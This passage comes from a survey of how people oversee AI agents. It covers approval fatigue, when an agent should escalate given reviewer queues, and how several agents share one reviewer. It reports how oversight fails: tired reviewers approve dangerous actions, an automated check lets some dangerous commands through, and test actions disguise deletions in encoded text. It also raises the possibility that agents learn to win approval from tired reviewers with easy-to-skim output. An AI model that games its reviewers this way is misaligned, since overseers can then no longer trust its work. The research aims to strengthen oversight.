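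A busy day therefore did less harm than several alerts arriving at once, some of them repeats. Ancker and colleagues also followed six new reminders for at least six months and found no steady decline in acceptance. However, an earlier study of alerts for recruiting patients to a clinical trial found that response rates fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. This evidence is all observational, and dismissing a repeated reminder is often the right decision. Still, it gives a fleet's owner a reason to look for duplicate questions before buying more reviewer hours.

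Review also gets worse when a request interrupts other work. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart "with a very specific goal" and having no interest in the unrelated update that popped up. Programmers are in much the same position when a permission prompt appears.

Corporate security teams have had similar trouble with network-monitoring software. In late 2013, thieves took about 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target, although its monitoring tools had raised alerts about their malware. Target later said its staff had looked at the activity and decided it didn't need immediate follow-up. Someone who wants a harmful action approved can also overload reviewers on purpose.

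A tired clinician who dismisses an alert and a tired programmer who approves a command are both choosing the answer that lets them get on with their work. Approval steps are particularly vulnerable to fatigue because the easy answer is to let the agent act.

### A model in which more review is less safe

If each request wears down the reviewer, an agent that escalates everything might let through more danger than one that holds some requests back. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) analyzes this possibility for a coding agent with a guard, an automated check that decides which actions can run immediately and which need a person's approval.

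The guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalates every action at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold sends more to the reviewer, who is perfect at first and then declines:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity))

Capacity here is the number of reviews a person can do in one session before becoming less careful, not an hourly rate. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action through the 25th review, 60% of them after 45 reviews and 20% from 65 reviews onward. A dangerous action can get through if the guard lets it run, or if the guard escalates it and the tired reviewer approves it. Turan varied the threshold across its range and counted both kinds of failure.

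| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Safest share of actions to escalate | Requests that makes, out of 125 | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 80 | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 80 | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 90 | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, safety peaks below full escalation. But the safest policy still sends far more than the reviewer can handle well, and with a capacity of 10 it sends 80. This is because even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one in five dangerous actions, while nothing further checks the actions the guard lets through. The best share to escalate is the same for capacities of 10 and 25, so the table gives little support for fine adjustments. Turan attributes the amount of danger that gets through to a weak guard and a deliberately hard set of actions, and defends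 only the shape of the curve.

That shape follows from the fatigue function, which Turan assumed rather than measured. It also depends on the guard telling harmless actions from dangerous ones. Suppose a reviewer has a capacity of 25 and there are 100 requests, 20 of them dangerous and spread evenly. If the guard escalates all of them, the reviewer catches about 11 of the dangerous ones. If it holds back 60 harmless requests, the reviewer catches about 19. If it holds back 60 at random, only eight dangerous ones reach the reviewer, who catches seven or eight. Sending fewer requests makes the system safer only when the requests left out are mostly harmless.

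Of the 125 actions in Turan's test set, 42 are labelled safe, 52 need approval and 31 should be blocked. The set is a hard test because more than half the actions are ambiguous or disguised, such as a deletion command hidden in encoded text. The guard could catch every dangerous action in it only by escalating nearly every safe one too. In a separate calculation, Turan ignored reviewer fatigue and counted a catastrophic miss as 50 times worse than a false alarm, which would justify escalating almost everything.

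People may not agree on which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model play three reviewers and label the set. Their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Because the reviewers were simulated, the agreement figure is at best a rough guide to how much real engineers would differ. The labels behind the table are one person's judgments, and the personas' majority label matched them 74% of the time.

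Results from Anthropic's testers provide a partial check on Turan's model. The testers started at about 17%, already below the 20% at which Turan's reviewer bottoms out. That lower level doesn't affect where the peak lies, because multiplying the reviewer's reliability by a constant lowers all catches by the same proportion. The peak depends on how steeply care declines. The testers fell to 5%, less than a third of where they started, which is not far from the drop to a fifth that Turan assumed. But two points from one trial don't show whether reviewers hold steady for 25 requests and then slip, or begin slipping at the second.

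### Sending fewer cases to a tired reviewer

A policy can also account for fatigue case by case. In machine learning, a system that "learns to defer" decides which cases to answer itself and which to hand to a human expert. Most such systems assume that the expert performs equally well all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases, compared with about 50 on a typical day.

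Their method, FALCON, counts the cases the person has already handled and uses that count, along with the case itself, to choose who answers. The simulated expert's accuracy rises slightly over the first few cases, peaks, and then declines along an S-shaped curve. FALCON learns by trial and error over sessions of 100 or 200 images, with a reward for each correct answer and a penalty if the person's share of the work falls outside a set range. A hard image tends to go to the person early in the session, but near the end it may stay with the AI, which might be wrong but isn't affected by fatigue.

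The researchers compared FALCON with four existing methods on four sets of images, including slides of colon tissue, and averaged accuracy over every possible split of the work. FALCON led by roughly one to three percentage points. In a further test on photographs of everyday objects, its lead over the best rival grew from 0.8 points when the expert barely tired to 3.8 under normal fatigue and 5.0 when the expert's accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases. These figures are for versions trained on the matching fatigue pattern.

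No person took part in these tests. The closest link to real reviewers is a fatigue curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which the share of cancers that radiologists correctly recalled fell from 78% to 66% over 100 films. Zhang and colleagues applied that curve to their colon slides, and FALCON still performed better than the alternatives. In the simulation, every case is equally tiring and the expert recovers only overnight. A tired expert also picks a wrong answer at random, whereas a tired reviewer of permission requests tends to approve them. FALCON may therefore understate the danger of sending risky commands to someone late in the day.

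A fleet of agents has to keep one shared count of the past cases each reviewer has handled. If ten agents each ran FALCON with a separate count and asked the same reviewer three questions, each would treat the reviewer as fresh, even though that person had answered thirty.

### Protecting the reviewer's judgment

Breaks and shorter sessions can restore a tired reviewer, but some of the harm may last longer. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who supervise agents stop practising the work themselves and so lose the skills they need to notice mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this pattern in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as it does more by itself.

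Mitchell and colleagues add that training could create a feedback loop. If a developer counts each approval as a sign of good work and trains the next version on it, agents will learn whatever earns approval from tired people, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers will then read carefully even less often, though nobody intended that result. They present the loop as a possibility and don't document a case. Much of their evidence on declining skills also comes from people who used AI to write or think through a problem, which is different from approving an agent's actions.

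Mitchell and colleagues sort their remedies into six groups: deliberate friction, better design of decisions, monitoring of reviewers, training, scheduling and the design of the reviewer's job. Friction makes reviewers think before deciding, for example by having them write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer the question "what assumption does this approval rest on?" In a fleet, this uses up the capacity it is meant to protect. Suppose a reviewer can handle 20 cases an hour and 18 arrive. One extra minute per case cuts capacity to 15 and raises the load to 1.2, so the backlog keeps growing. A ten-minute break every hour would also push the load above 1. Friction is therefore practical only for the few decisions that justify it, and Mitchell and colleagues reserve their questions for high-stakes moments.

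Better-designed requests leave reviewers time for that effort. An agent can finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes at once, so that the reviewer answers once and sees how they fit together. The reviewer can also agree in advance which actions need no approval. Judging by the figures for plans, people are far more willing to reject a request of this size than a single command. But one bad change is easier to miss in a larger batch, and the reviewer has fewer chances to stop an agent that went wrong at the start.

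The remaining groups of proposals concern the reviewer and the employer. Reviewers can rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI. Employers can drop output targets that punish careful reading, and can stop people from approving work when they benefit from its completion. They can also watch for signs of fatigue, such as faster reviews with an unchanged approval rate, or missed errors that were planted as a test. The authors concede that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use it against the reviewers it is meant to help. The proposals draw on research in other fields and are largely untested on people who supervise many agents.

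They discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen. The experienced users in Anthropic's autonomy study give the objection some support, since they let more actions run without approval but interrupted more often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats their behaviour as a change in the form of oversight rather than a loss of it. Counting those interruptions can't show whether they stop the dangerous actions that a careful approver would have refused.

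### The case for reading everything at first

Some people who accept all this still defend approval steps. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, a short essay by an adviser on AI governance, points out that early in a deployment, people learn what the system does by reading every output. Problems arise later, once the step has become routine and the volume has grown.

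A manager who reads an invoicing agent's first 200 decisions may catch only two mistakes, but will learn which suppliers' invoices it has trouble with and how it words a guess. Without that knowledge, nobody can sensibly decide which actions need no approval. The reviewer learns less from each case that resembles earlier ones, but still tires from reading it. This argues for reviewing every decision until the reviewer is no longer surprised, and doing so again if the agent gets a new model or a new kind of task.

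Approval also remains reasonable when the stakes are high and requests are few. Anthropic made auto mode the default but still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but he notes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) that the automated check let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, because that protection doesn't depend on anyone reading the requests.

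Full review is hardest to sustain when a company launches ten agents in the same week, because one reviewer has to learn ten systems just as requests peak. Launching the agents one at a time would let the reviewer get to know each one while still having attention to spare.

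## When to escalate, given how long the queue is

An agent with a fixed escalation threshold sends the same cases to a reviewer who has thirty waiting as to one who has none. A better rule would make the agent ask less readily as the queue grows. Researchers have derived such rules by adding a queue to learning to defer, the problem that FALCON tackles for an expert who tires. (To defer a case is to escalate it, and the expert is the reviewer.)

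### Learning to defer

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the problem, using a model that can either predict an answer or output "PASS", which leaves the decision to a person. Earlier work, known as rejection learning, gave the model a constant penalty for each pass, so it passed whenever its confidence was low. Madras and colleagues instead trained the model on the errors of the whole system, including the person's. In their example, a model is bad at detecting non-pigmented melanoma. Rejection learning would send those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

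Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, split the system into a classifier, which answers, and a rejector, which decides who answers. Their method trains both together and, in theory, leads to the best possible rule. If asking has no downside and all mistakes are equally bad, that rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. If the expert is always right but asking is always c times as bad as an error, the system should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. For example, if asking is a tenth as bad as an error, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% confident.

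In both formulations, the cost of asking can depend on the case and on the expert's mistakes, but not on how many other cases are waiting. That is reasonable for a company that pays online workers per answer and can always find more of them. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) argues that it is wrong for a fixed team, because each case the team accepts delays the ones behind it. For an accountant, the right value of c is low at nine o'clock, when no questions are waiting, and much higher at eleven, after a burst of them.

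### A threshold that falls as the queue grows

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) replaced the constant with a cost that depends on the queue. In the paper's model, time passes in rounds. When a query arrives, a language model drafts an answer and the system records a confidence level. The system then either returns the draft or escalates the query, which joins a queue of limited length. The reviewers clear cases at random times and always give the correct answer. The system incurs a review cost for each escalation, an error cost for each wrong draft it returns, and a waiting cost per round for each case in the queue.

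Let h be the probability that a draft at a given confidence level is correct. Returning the draft has an expected cost of the error cost × (1 − h). Escalating has a marginal cost M, which is the review cost plus the expected increase in all later costs from having one more case in the queue. The system should escalate when

error cost × (1 − h) > M

or, rearranged, when

h < 1 − M / error cost.

The right-hand side is the accuracy threshold. It has the same form as the 1 − c rule, except that M changes with the queue.

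Suppose an error costs 100. With a short queue and a marginal cost M of 10, the threshold is 0.90, so the system escalates any draft that is less than 90% likely to be correct. With a longer queue and an M of 40, the threshold drops to 0.60. A draft that is 75% likely to be correct has an expected error cost of 25, so the system escalates it when the queue is short and returns it when the queue is longer. The part of M that exceeds the review cost reflects demand for the reviewer's attention, so it rises when the reviewer is busy.

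M usually has to be computed by working backwards from the end of the run, but in the last round, when no more queries can arrive, there is a simple formula:

M = review cost + waiting cost × ((cases waiting + 1) / p − 1)

where p is the probability that the reviewer clears a case in a given round. In the main experiments, if we scale the error cost to 100, a review costs 25, waiting costs 3 per round, and p is 0.35.

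| Cases already waiting | Marginal cost of escalating | Escalate if the draft's chance of being correct is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 69% |
| 2 | 48 | 52% |
| 4 | 65 | 35% |
| 6 | 82 | 18% |

These figures include only the new case's own wait. In earlier rounds the marginal cost is at least as high, because the new case can also delay later ones. Saketos and colleagues prove that M never falls as the queue gets longer, for any confidence levels and any number of remaining rounds. Each confidence level therefore has a queue length at which the system stops escalating cases at that level.

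Under this rule, a shortage of reviewers leads to more errors and may not lengthen the queue. In one simulation, the researchers varied p while the system learned and applied the rule. The queue averaged 0.74 cases whether the reviewer cleared a case in 20% or 50% of rounds, but the system answered 77% of queries correctly with the slower reviewer and 89% with the faster one.

### Using the queue length as a price

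Computing M requires knowing how often queries arrive and how fast reviewers work. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) gives a rule that doesn't need a forecast of arrivals or staffing. The rule is for a social platform where software decides whether each post stays up and people review some of those decisions. In 2023, Facebook had about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month.

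Their system sends a post to review if

β × r × ℓ ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting

where r is the expected loss per period from relying on the software's decision, ℓ is how long the post stays in circulation, and β sets how much weight errors get relative to delay. If the left-hand side is 5 for some type of post, the system stops sending that type once six are waiting. The queue itself acts as the price, since it grows when arrivals increase or reviewers go home.

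An example with a single type of post shows why a fixed threshold fails. One post arrives in each period, and the reviewer finishes one every two periods on average. All posts look the same to the software, so a fixed threshold sends either all of them to review or none. Sending none leaves the reviewer idle, while sending all of them makes the queue grow until most posts go out of circulation before anyone reads them. Either way, the average loss compared with an ideal allocation of the reviewer's time grows in proportion to ℓ, whereas with the queue-based rule it grows only with the square root of ℓ.

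### Why an overconfident system gets no correction

Both rules depend on how often the software is right, which nobody knows at the start. A model's stated confidence is at best a rough guide, so the system has to learn the accuracy h of each confidence level from the reviewers' answers. Reviewers check a draft only if the system escalates the query, and their answer arrives only after the query reaches the front of the queue.

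Selective feedback makes overestimates much more harmful than underestimates. Suppose drafts at one confidence level are right 40% of the time and the threshold is 0.60, so the system should escalate them. There is a 40% chance that the first draft the reviewer checks is correct, which would make the observed accuracy 100%. A system that relies on the observed average then stops escalating at that level and, unless more such cases are already in the queue, never gets the data to correct its estimate. With an error cost of 100, it loses 20 on every such query, because it accepts an expected error cost of 60 to avoid a marginal cost of 40. If the first draft had been wrong, the system would have kept escalating and its estimate would have improved.

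KL-PBD, the algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose, avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate of accuracy. (The name refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and to "pessimistic Bellman deferral".) For each confidence level, it takes the lowest accuracy q that is still plausible given the n drafts checked so far, which is the smallest q that satisfies

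n × kl(observed accuracy, q) ≤ log T + log log T

where T is the total number of rounds and kl is the divergence between two yes-or-no outcomes with those probabilities. It then applies the threshold rule as if q were the true accuracy.

If every checked draft has been correct, q equals e raised to the power −(log T + log log T)/n. Over 100,000 rounds, ten correct drafts out of ten give a q of only 0.25, and a hundred out of a hundred give 0.87. At a threshold of 0.60, the system needs 28 correct drafts in a row before it stops escalating drafts at a given confidence level. The threshold still falls when many cases are waiting, so the system may stop checking a confidence level that it would keep checking if the queue were short.

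Low estimates also raise the system's forecast of future escalations, and therefore its estimate of M, which can cause it to return some drafts it should have escalated. The proof of the algorithm's performance has to show that these mistakes remain limited.

Regret measures that performance as the extra loss compared with a system that knows every accuracy from the start and faces the same queue. With K confidence levels and T queries, regret is at most of order √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. With a hundred times as many queries, this bound is about ten times as large, so the bound per query falls to about a tenth. If every accuracy that differs from a threshold differs by at least γ, regret is only of order K log T / γ. Learning is slow when γ is small because it takes many checks to tell an accuracy of 0.59 from a threshold of 0.60. The researchers also prove that, apart from logarithmic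 factors, no algorithm can guarantee a better worst case.

Cautious estimates may not be enough if reviewers don't take cases in order of arrival. Lykouris and Weng describe a platform where reviewers always work on the type of post with the longest queue. Text posts, half of them harmful, arrive first and keep the longest queue. Videos are harmful 95% of the time, but they circulate only briefly, so few queue. Reviewers almost certainly never see a video. Without data on videos, the software keeps estimating their harm as zero and leaves them all up. Lykouris and Weng propose reserving one place for a post whose review would improve the software's estimates, and having reviewers handle that post first.

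### Tests on mathematics and medical questions

Saketos and colleagues tested KL-PBD on three sets of questions: GSM8K (school mathematics), NuminaMath (competition mathematics) and MedMCQA (multiple-choice questions from medical exams). They used three small Qwen models, open models from Alibaba. A model generated twenty answers to each question. The system used the most common answer as its draft and the share of answers matching it as its confidence. The researchers used the answer key in place of a reviewer.

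The table gives the average regret after 100,000 queries for Qwen3-4B, the largest of the three models. One unit of regret equals the penalty for one wrong answer.

| How the system decides | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+, a less cautious version | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Relies on the observed average | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Takes the model's confidence at face value | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
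| KL-PBD+ without the queue | 71 | 4,985 | 5,248 |

The last row isolates the effect of the queue. That system estimates accuracy the same way as KL-PBD+, but it counts only the review cost when deciding whether to escalate, and it holds back only when the queue is full. This made its regret 130 times as high on the medical questions. On GSM8K its regret only doubled, because the model was right about 95% of the time and the queue was nearly always empty.

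The advantage of accounting for the queue also disappears when reviewers are fast enough. In a separate test on the medical questions, with 50,000 queries, both versions had a regret of 42 when the reviewer cleared a case every round. When the reviewer cleared a case in 70% of rounds, the version that accounted for the queue had a regret of 30, and the version that didn't had a regret of 285. At 20%, the figures were 36 and 8,605.

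Trusting the model's confidence worked well where that confidence was roughly accurate. On NuminaMath, it beat the standard KL-PBD over 100,000 queries. It failed on the medical questions, where Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time even when all twenty answers agreed. Relying on the observed average gave erratic results. Across 100 runs with the smallest model on NuminaMath, regret ranged from 11 to 10,658, and the runs with the fewest escalations tended to be the worst, as one would expect if early luck had cut off the feedback.

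KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. It is more cautious about a confidence level when reviewers have checked only a small share of the cases at that level, whereas KL-PBD applies the same standard to every level. The regret bounds apply to KL-PBD, so KL-PBD+ doesn't have the same guarantee. Caution also makes KL-PBD keep escalating some of a good model's drafts unnecessarily, because it has less evidence about that model. Halfway through a run on GSM8K, it had collected 2,649 checked answers for Qwen3-4B and 9,901 for the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B.

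These results are good evidence that the queue matters for this kind of decision, but no person reviewed anything in the tests. Exam questions also have one correct answer, so a system can judge its confidence by comparing twenty drafts. An agent deciding whether a database table is safe to delete could generate twenty opinions that all lack the same fact.

### When reviewers make mistakes

The threshold formula assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is right with probability e, escalating also has an expected error cost, and the threshold becomes e − M / error cost. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the thresholds of 0.90 and 0.60 in the earlier example fall to 0.80 and 0.50. If approval fatigue lowers e as cases accumulate, the thresholds fall further.

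Reviewers' mistakes also corrupt what the system learns. A person who approves nearly every request will record nearly every draft as correct. The system's accuracy estimates then rise towards 100%, and statistical caution about small samples doesn't correct for that. Someone would have to check a sample of cases more carefully than usual to correct the estimates.

Even a reviewer who isn't tired may check less when busy. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that checks AI drafts, where each extra minute of checking catches fewer additional errors. Since time spent on one draft delays all the other work, the best response to a long queue is to check only the riskier drafts and spend less time on each. The value of e therefore depends on the load even for a rational reviewer.

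In their model, errors that get through can come back to the same team as repair work. Saketos and colleagues instead treat an error as a one-time penalty that adds nothing to the queue, which can understate the harm of escalating less. Suppose a review takes three minutes and repairing a wrong answer takes the same person thirty. Returning a draft without review when it has an 80% chance of being correct then creates an expected six minutes of repair work, twice the time the review would have taken. Not escalating such cases can help during a short burst, because the repairs come later, but it makes the queue worse if the overload lasts.

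### Unequal stakes and cases that someone must see

Saketos and colleagues give every error the same known cost, but one agent mistake may waste a minute and another may destroy a customer's records. The formula can handle this if each case has its own error cost. At a marginal cost of 40, the threshold is 0.20 for an error that costs 50 and 0.996 for one that costs 10,000. But a wrong estimate of the error cost can lead to a wrong decision. An agent that puts the cost of a mistake at 100 when it is really 10,000 will go ahead with a 70% chance of being right, when it should have escalated.

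Agents can also do nothing, an option the model leaves out. A system that answers queries must return a draft if it doesn't escalate, even when the queue is full, but an agent about to delete a table can leave it alone. If the expected loss from deleting the table is 30, the marginal loss from asking is 40 and the loss from keeping an unused table is 5, the agent should keep it. When reviewers are busy, doing nothing is often a safer default than acting without asking.

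The model also assumes that one system sees the whole queue and makes every decision, whereas agents with different tasks would have to coordinate. It treats queries as arriving independently, so it can't represent an event like the San Francisco power cut. It also assumes that the AI's accuracy at each confidence level never changes. If an update makes the AI less accurate at a level that the system no longer escalates, no feedback will reveal it. Sending a small random share of those cases to a reviewer would provide that feedback, but the reviewer would have to check some drafts that are probably correct.

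Wang and Rachev do allow the AI's reliability to change. Their system escalates less as the backlog grows, as in the other models, but more when the AI becomes unreliable. The second result requires assuming that the extra risk of errors outweighs the extra congestion. That seems plausible for fraud or medical cases, where a missed problem can do far more harm than a delay.

They also consider organisations that refuse to let software decide the riskiest cases, however long the queue is. If these mandatory cases arrive faster on average than reviewers can handle them, no escalation policy can both follow this rule and keep the queue from growing indefinitely. Suppose a team can handle 20 cases an hour. Normally 10 mandatory cases arrive each hour, but for a fifth of the time the AI is unreliable and the number rises to 40. The average is 16, so the queue is stable in the long run, but if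 the AI is unreliable for five hours, it leaves a backlog of 100 cases that takes another ten hours to clear. If the normal figure were 16 instead of 10, the average would be 20.8, and the organisation would have to add reviewers, take on less work or accept more risk.

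## Coordinating several agents that share one person

A threshold that depends on the queue determines whether a system escalates or goes ahead. An agent that lacks a fact can also look for it elsewhere or work on the parts of its task that don't depend on it. When several agents share a reviewer, the best choice for each one also depends on what the others need. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this problem. In its opening example, two coding agents work for the same person. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is writing a checkout page and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have stopped, and the person can answer only one at a time.

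*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of people who use Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, manage three or more agents simultaneously at some point each week.

### Searching, working or asking

In Wang and colleagues' model, each agent has one task and lacks one fact it needs to complete it. Suppose a manager has several agents that each handle a purchase, and one of them doesn't know the longest delivery time the manager would accept. The limit may be in the records of earlier orders, or only the manager may know it. The agent can do some work without the limit, such as comparing suppliers' prices. It completes the task once it has done that work and learned the limit.

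In each time period, an agent can either make one search or do one unit of work. It can also send a question and keep searching or working while it waits. If it finds the answer first, it withdraws the question. The reviewer is available in each period with probability a and answers at most one question per period. A central controller decides which questions to send, which one the reviewer answers, and what each agent does.

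The controller tries to minimise the expected total of four costs:

- w, the task's delay weight, for each period in which the task is unfinished
- c for each search
- κ for each question sent, which represents the interruption
- η for each answer, which represents the reviewer's time

A withdrawn question incurs κ but not η.

Let p be the probability that the records contain the fact, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

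q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

The numerator is the probability that the fact is there, the first k searches miss it and the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that the first k searches fail, whether or not the fact is there. If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failure, 4% after four and 2% after five.

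Now suppose an agent has finished its independent work, its question is waiting, and the reviewer is away. It should search again if

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

A successful search saves the reviewer's time, η, and the rest of the wait, which lasts 1/a periods on average, with a loss of w in each. If w and η are 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1, the part in brackets is 3. The agent should then keep searching while its chance of success is above 3.3%, so it should stop after five failed searches.

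The penalty for interrupting, κ, doesn't appear in this condition because the agent has already incurred it, but κ does affect when the agent should ask. In the same example, the agent should ask at once if κ is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if κ is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. When κ is low, the agent should ask immediately and search while waiting. When κ is very high, it should search for longer before asking than it would if its question were already in the queue.

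### Why a busy agent may ask sooner

An agent with other work to do might seem to have less reason to bother the reviewer, since it can stay useful in the meantime. Wang and colleagues prove that it can have more reason. Take two agents that are identical except that one has a unit of work left. Let a single search settle whether the records contain the fact (α is 1), with a probability of 0.5 that they do. The other values are 1 for w, κ and η, 0.1 for a search and 0.5 for availability. Their formulas then give these expected costs:

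| Work left | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no work left wastes time while it waits for an answer, so it should search the records first. An agent with a unit of work left has to do that work anyway, so it loses no time if the answer arrives while it is working, whereas a search would delay the work. When the unit of work is added, the chance that the reviewer has to answer rises from 50% to 75%, and the expected number of searches halves.

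In this example, the best first step changes only if p is between 0.42 and 0.525, and choosing the wrong step makes little difference to the total. But the effect on the reviewer's workload is widespread. When agents could search repeatedly, one more unit of work raised the optimal number of answers in at least 88% of the single-task settings that Wang and colleagues examined, and in most groups of four tasks that shared a reviewer.

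The argument assumes that an agent can use an answer that arrives partway through its work. Experiments in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) support this. Language models started on mathematics problems with a detail missing, received it while reasoning, and could use it without extra training.

It also assumes that the agent can tell which work doesn't depend on the missing fact. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when agents continue without a fact they need. The study removed details from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied them at set points during the work. In tool-use tests, when agents learned the goal a tenth of the way through, at least one of three attempts succeeded 78% of the time. That fell to 50% when they learned it 30% of the way through, and was 40% when they never did. When the missing detail was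 a source of data, success fell more slowly, from 46% at the first point to 36% halfway through. Agents that learned it near the end succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 33% for those that never did.

Unlike agents in Wang and colleagues' model, these agents had to act on guesses because they could not ask questions. A real agent would similarly be guessing if it misjudged which work was independent of the answer and did that work while its question waited. That is a reason to ask early, especially when the agent is unsure of the goal. In a separate test by Gulati and colleagues, older models could choose when to ask. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

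### Letting agents withdraw a question

Some agent software makes an agent stop looking for an answer once it has asked the person, so an agent with a promising search puts off its question. If the agent can keep looking and withdraw the question if it finds the answer, it has less reason to wait.

In the example with one unit of work, an agent that can't withdraw its question should search first, which gives an expected loss of 3.60. An agent that can withdraw its question should ask at once, which lowers the expected loss to 3.55. If the reviewer is available, the answer arrives while the agent works. Otherwise, the agent searches and withdraws the question if the search succeeds. Faster completion reduces the expected loss by 0.75 and fewer searches reduce it by 0.05, while extra questions add 0.50 and extra answers add 0.25. The chance that the reviewer has to answer rises from 50% to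 75%, even though the agent can withdraw its question.

When agents could search repeatedly, the option to withdraw lowered the cost in every single-task setting tested, by an average of 1.9% to 6.6% depending on the kind of task. It also increased the number of answers in 19% to 40% of settings, so a manager who judged agents by how rarely they ask would reject the better design in those settings.

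The result depends on valuing the reviewer's attention correctly. In the worked example, asking at once stops being worthwhile if the penalty for an interruption rises from 1 to more than 1.1. The model keeps that penalty constant, but approval fatigue makes each interruption more harmful after many others. A controller that ignores this will send too many questions early on.

### Why no score for a single task is enough

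A simple way to decide which agent to answer first is to score each question using only information about its own task, such as its urgency and how likely the agent is to find the answer itself. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score always gives the best order. Their counterexample has three tasks with no independent work and a reviewer who is always available.

| Task | Delay weight | Chance that a search finds the fact |
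|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

A search costs 0.01, and sending a question and answering it cost 0.05 each. The expected total costs are:

| Tasks | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B, the reviewer answers one agent's question while the other agent searches. Answering A first is slightly better. It leaves B with a 90% chance of needing another period, for an expected weighted delay of 0.9. If the reviewer answers B first, A has a 25% chance of needing another period, but its weight is 4, so the expected weighted delay is 1.

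Only the reviewer can answer task C. If A goes first, there is a 90% chance that B and C will both still need the reviewer, in which case one of them will wait two more periods. If B goes first, A will probably find its own answer, so the reviewer can turn to C straight away. The expected delay cost after the first period is 1.85 if A goes first and 1.625 if B does. Tasks A and B have not changed, so a score based on each task alone can't rank A above B in one case and below it in the other.

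Such reversals are rare, though. Wang and colleagues generated random groups of three tasks and kept the 3,942 in which one of the first two should clearly go before the other. Adding the third task reversed that order in 2.0% of these groups and changed which task the reviewer should answer first in 0.8%, so a good score can still work well in practice.

*Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh et al., 2021) considers delivery robots that sometimes get stuck and need help from one of a few human operators. It treats this as a restless bandit, a problem of dividing limited attention among several processes that can change even when nobody attends to them. Each robot gets a score called a Whittle index, which is the smallest penalty on using an operator that would make helping that robot no longer worthwhile. The operators help the robots with the highest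 positive scores, one robot per operator.

This index is a penalty for using an operator's attention, and it depends only on one robot's situation. It exists only if raising the penalty never makes help worthwhile in a situation where it wasn't before. Between 940 and 999 of 1,000 random cases met that condition, depending on how much weight the model gave to future losses. In tests with up to four robots and two operators, the index rule's losses were at most 13% above the optimum. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of robots, and adding a robot doesn't change the others' indices.

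A stuck robot in that model stays stuck until an operator helps, but an agent may find the missing fact itself even after it has asked. Answering one agent therefore delays the others by an amount that depends on how likely they are to need the reviewer, which is why adding C reverses the order of A and B.

### The Pairwise Coordination Policy

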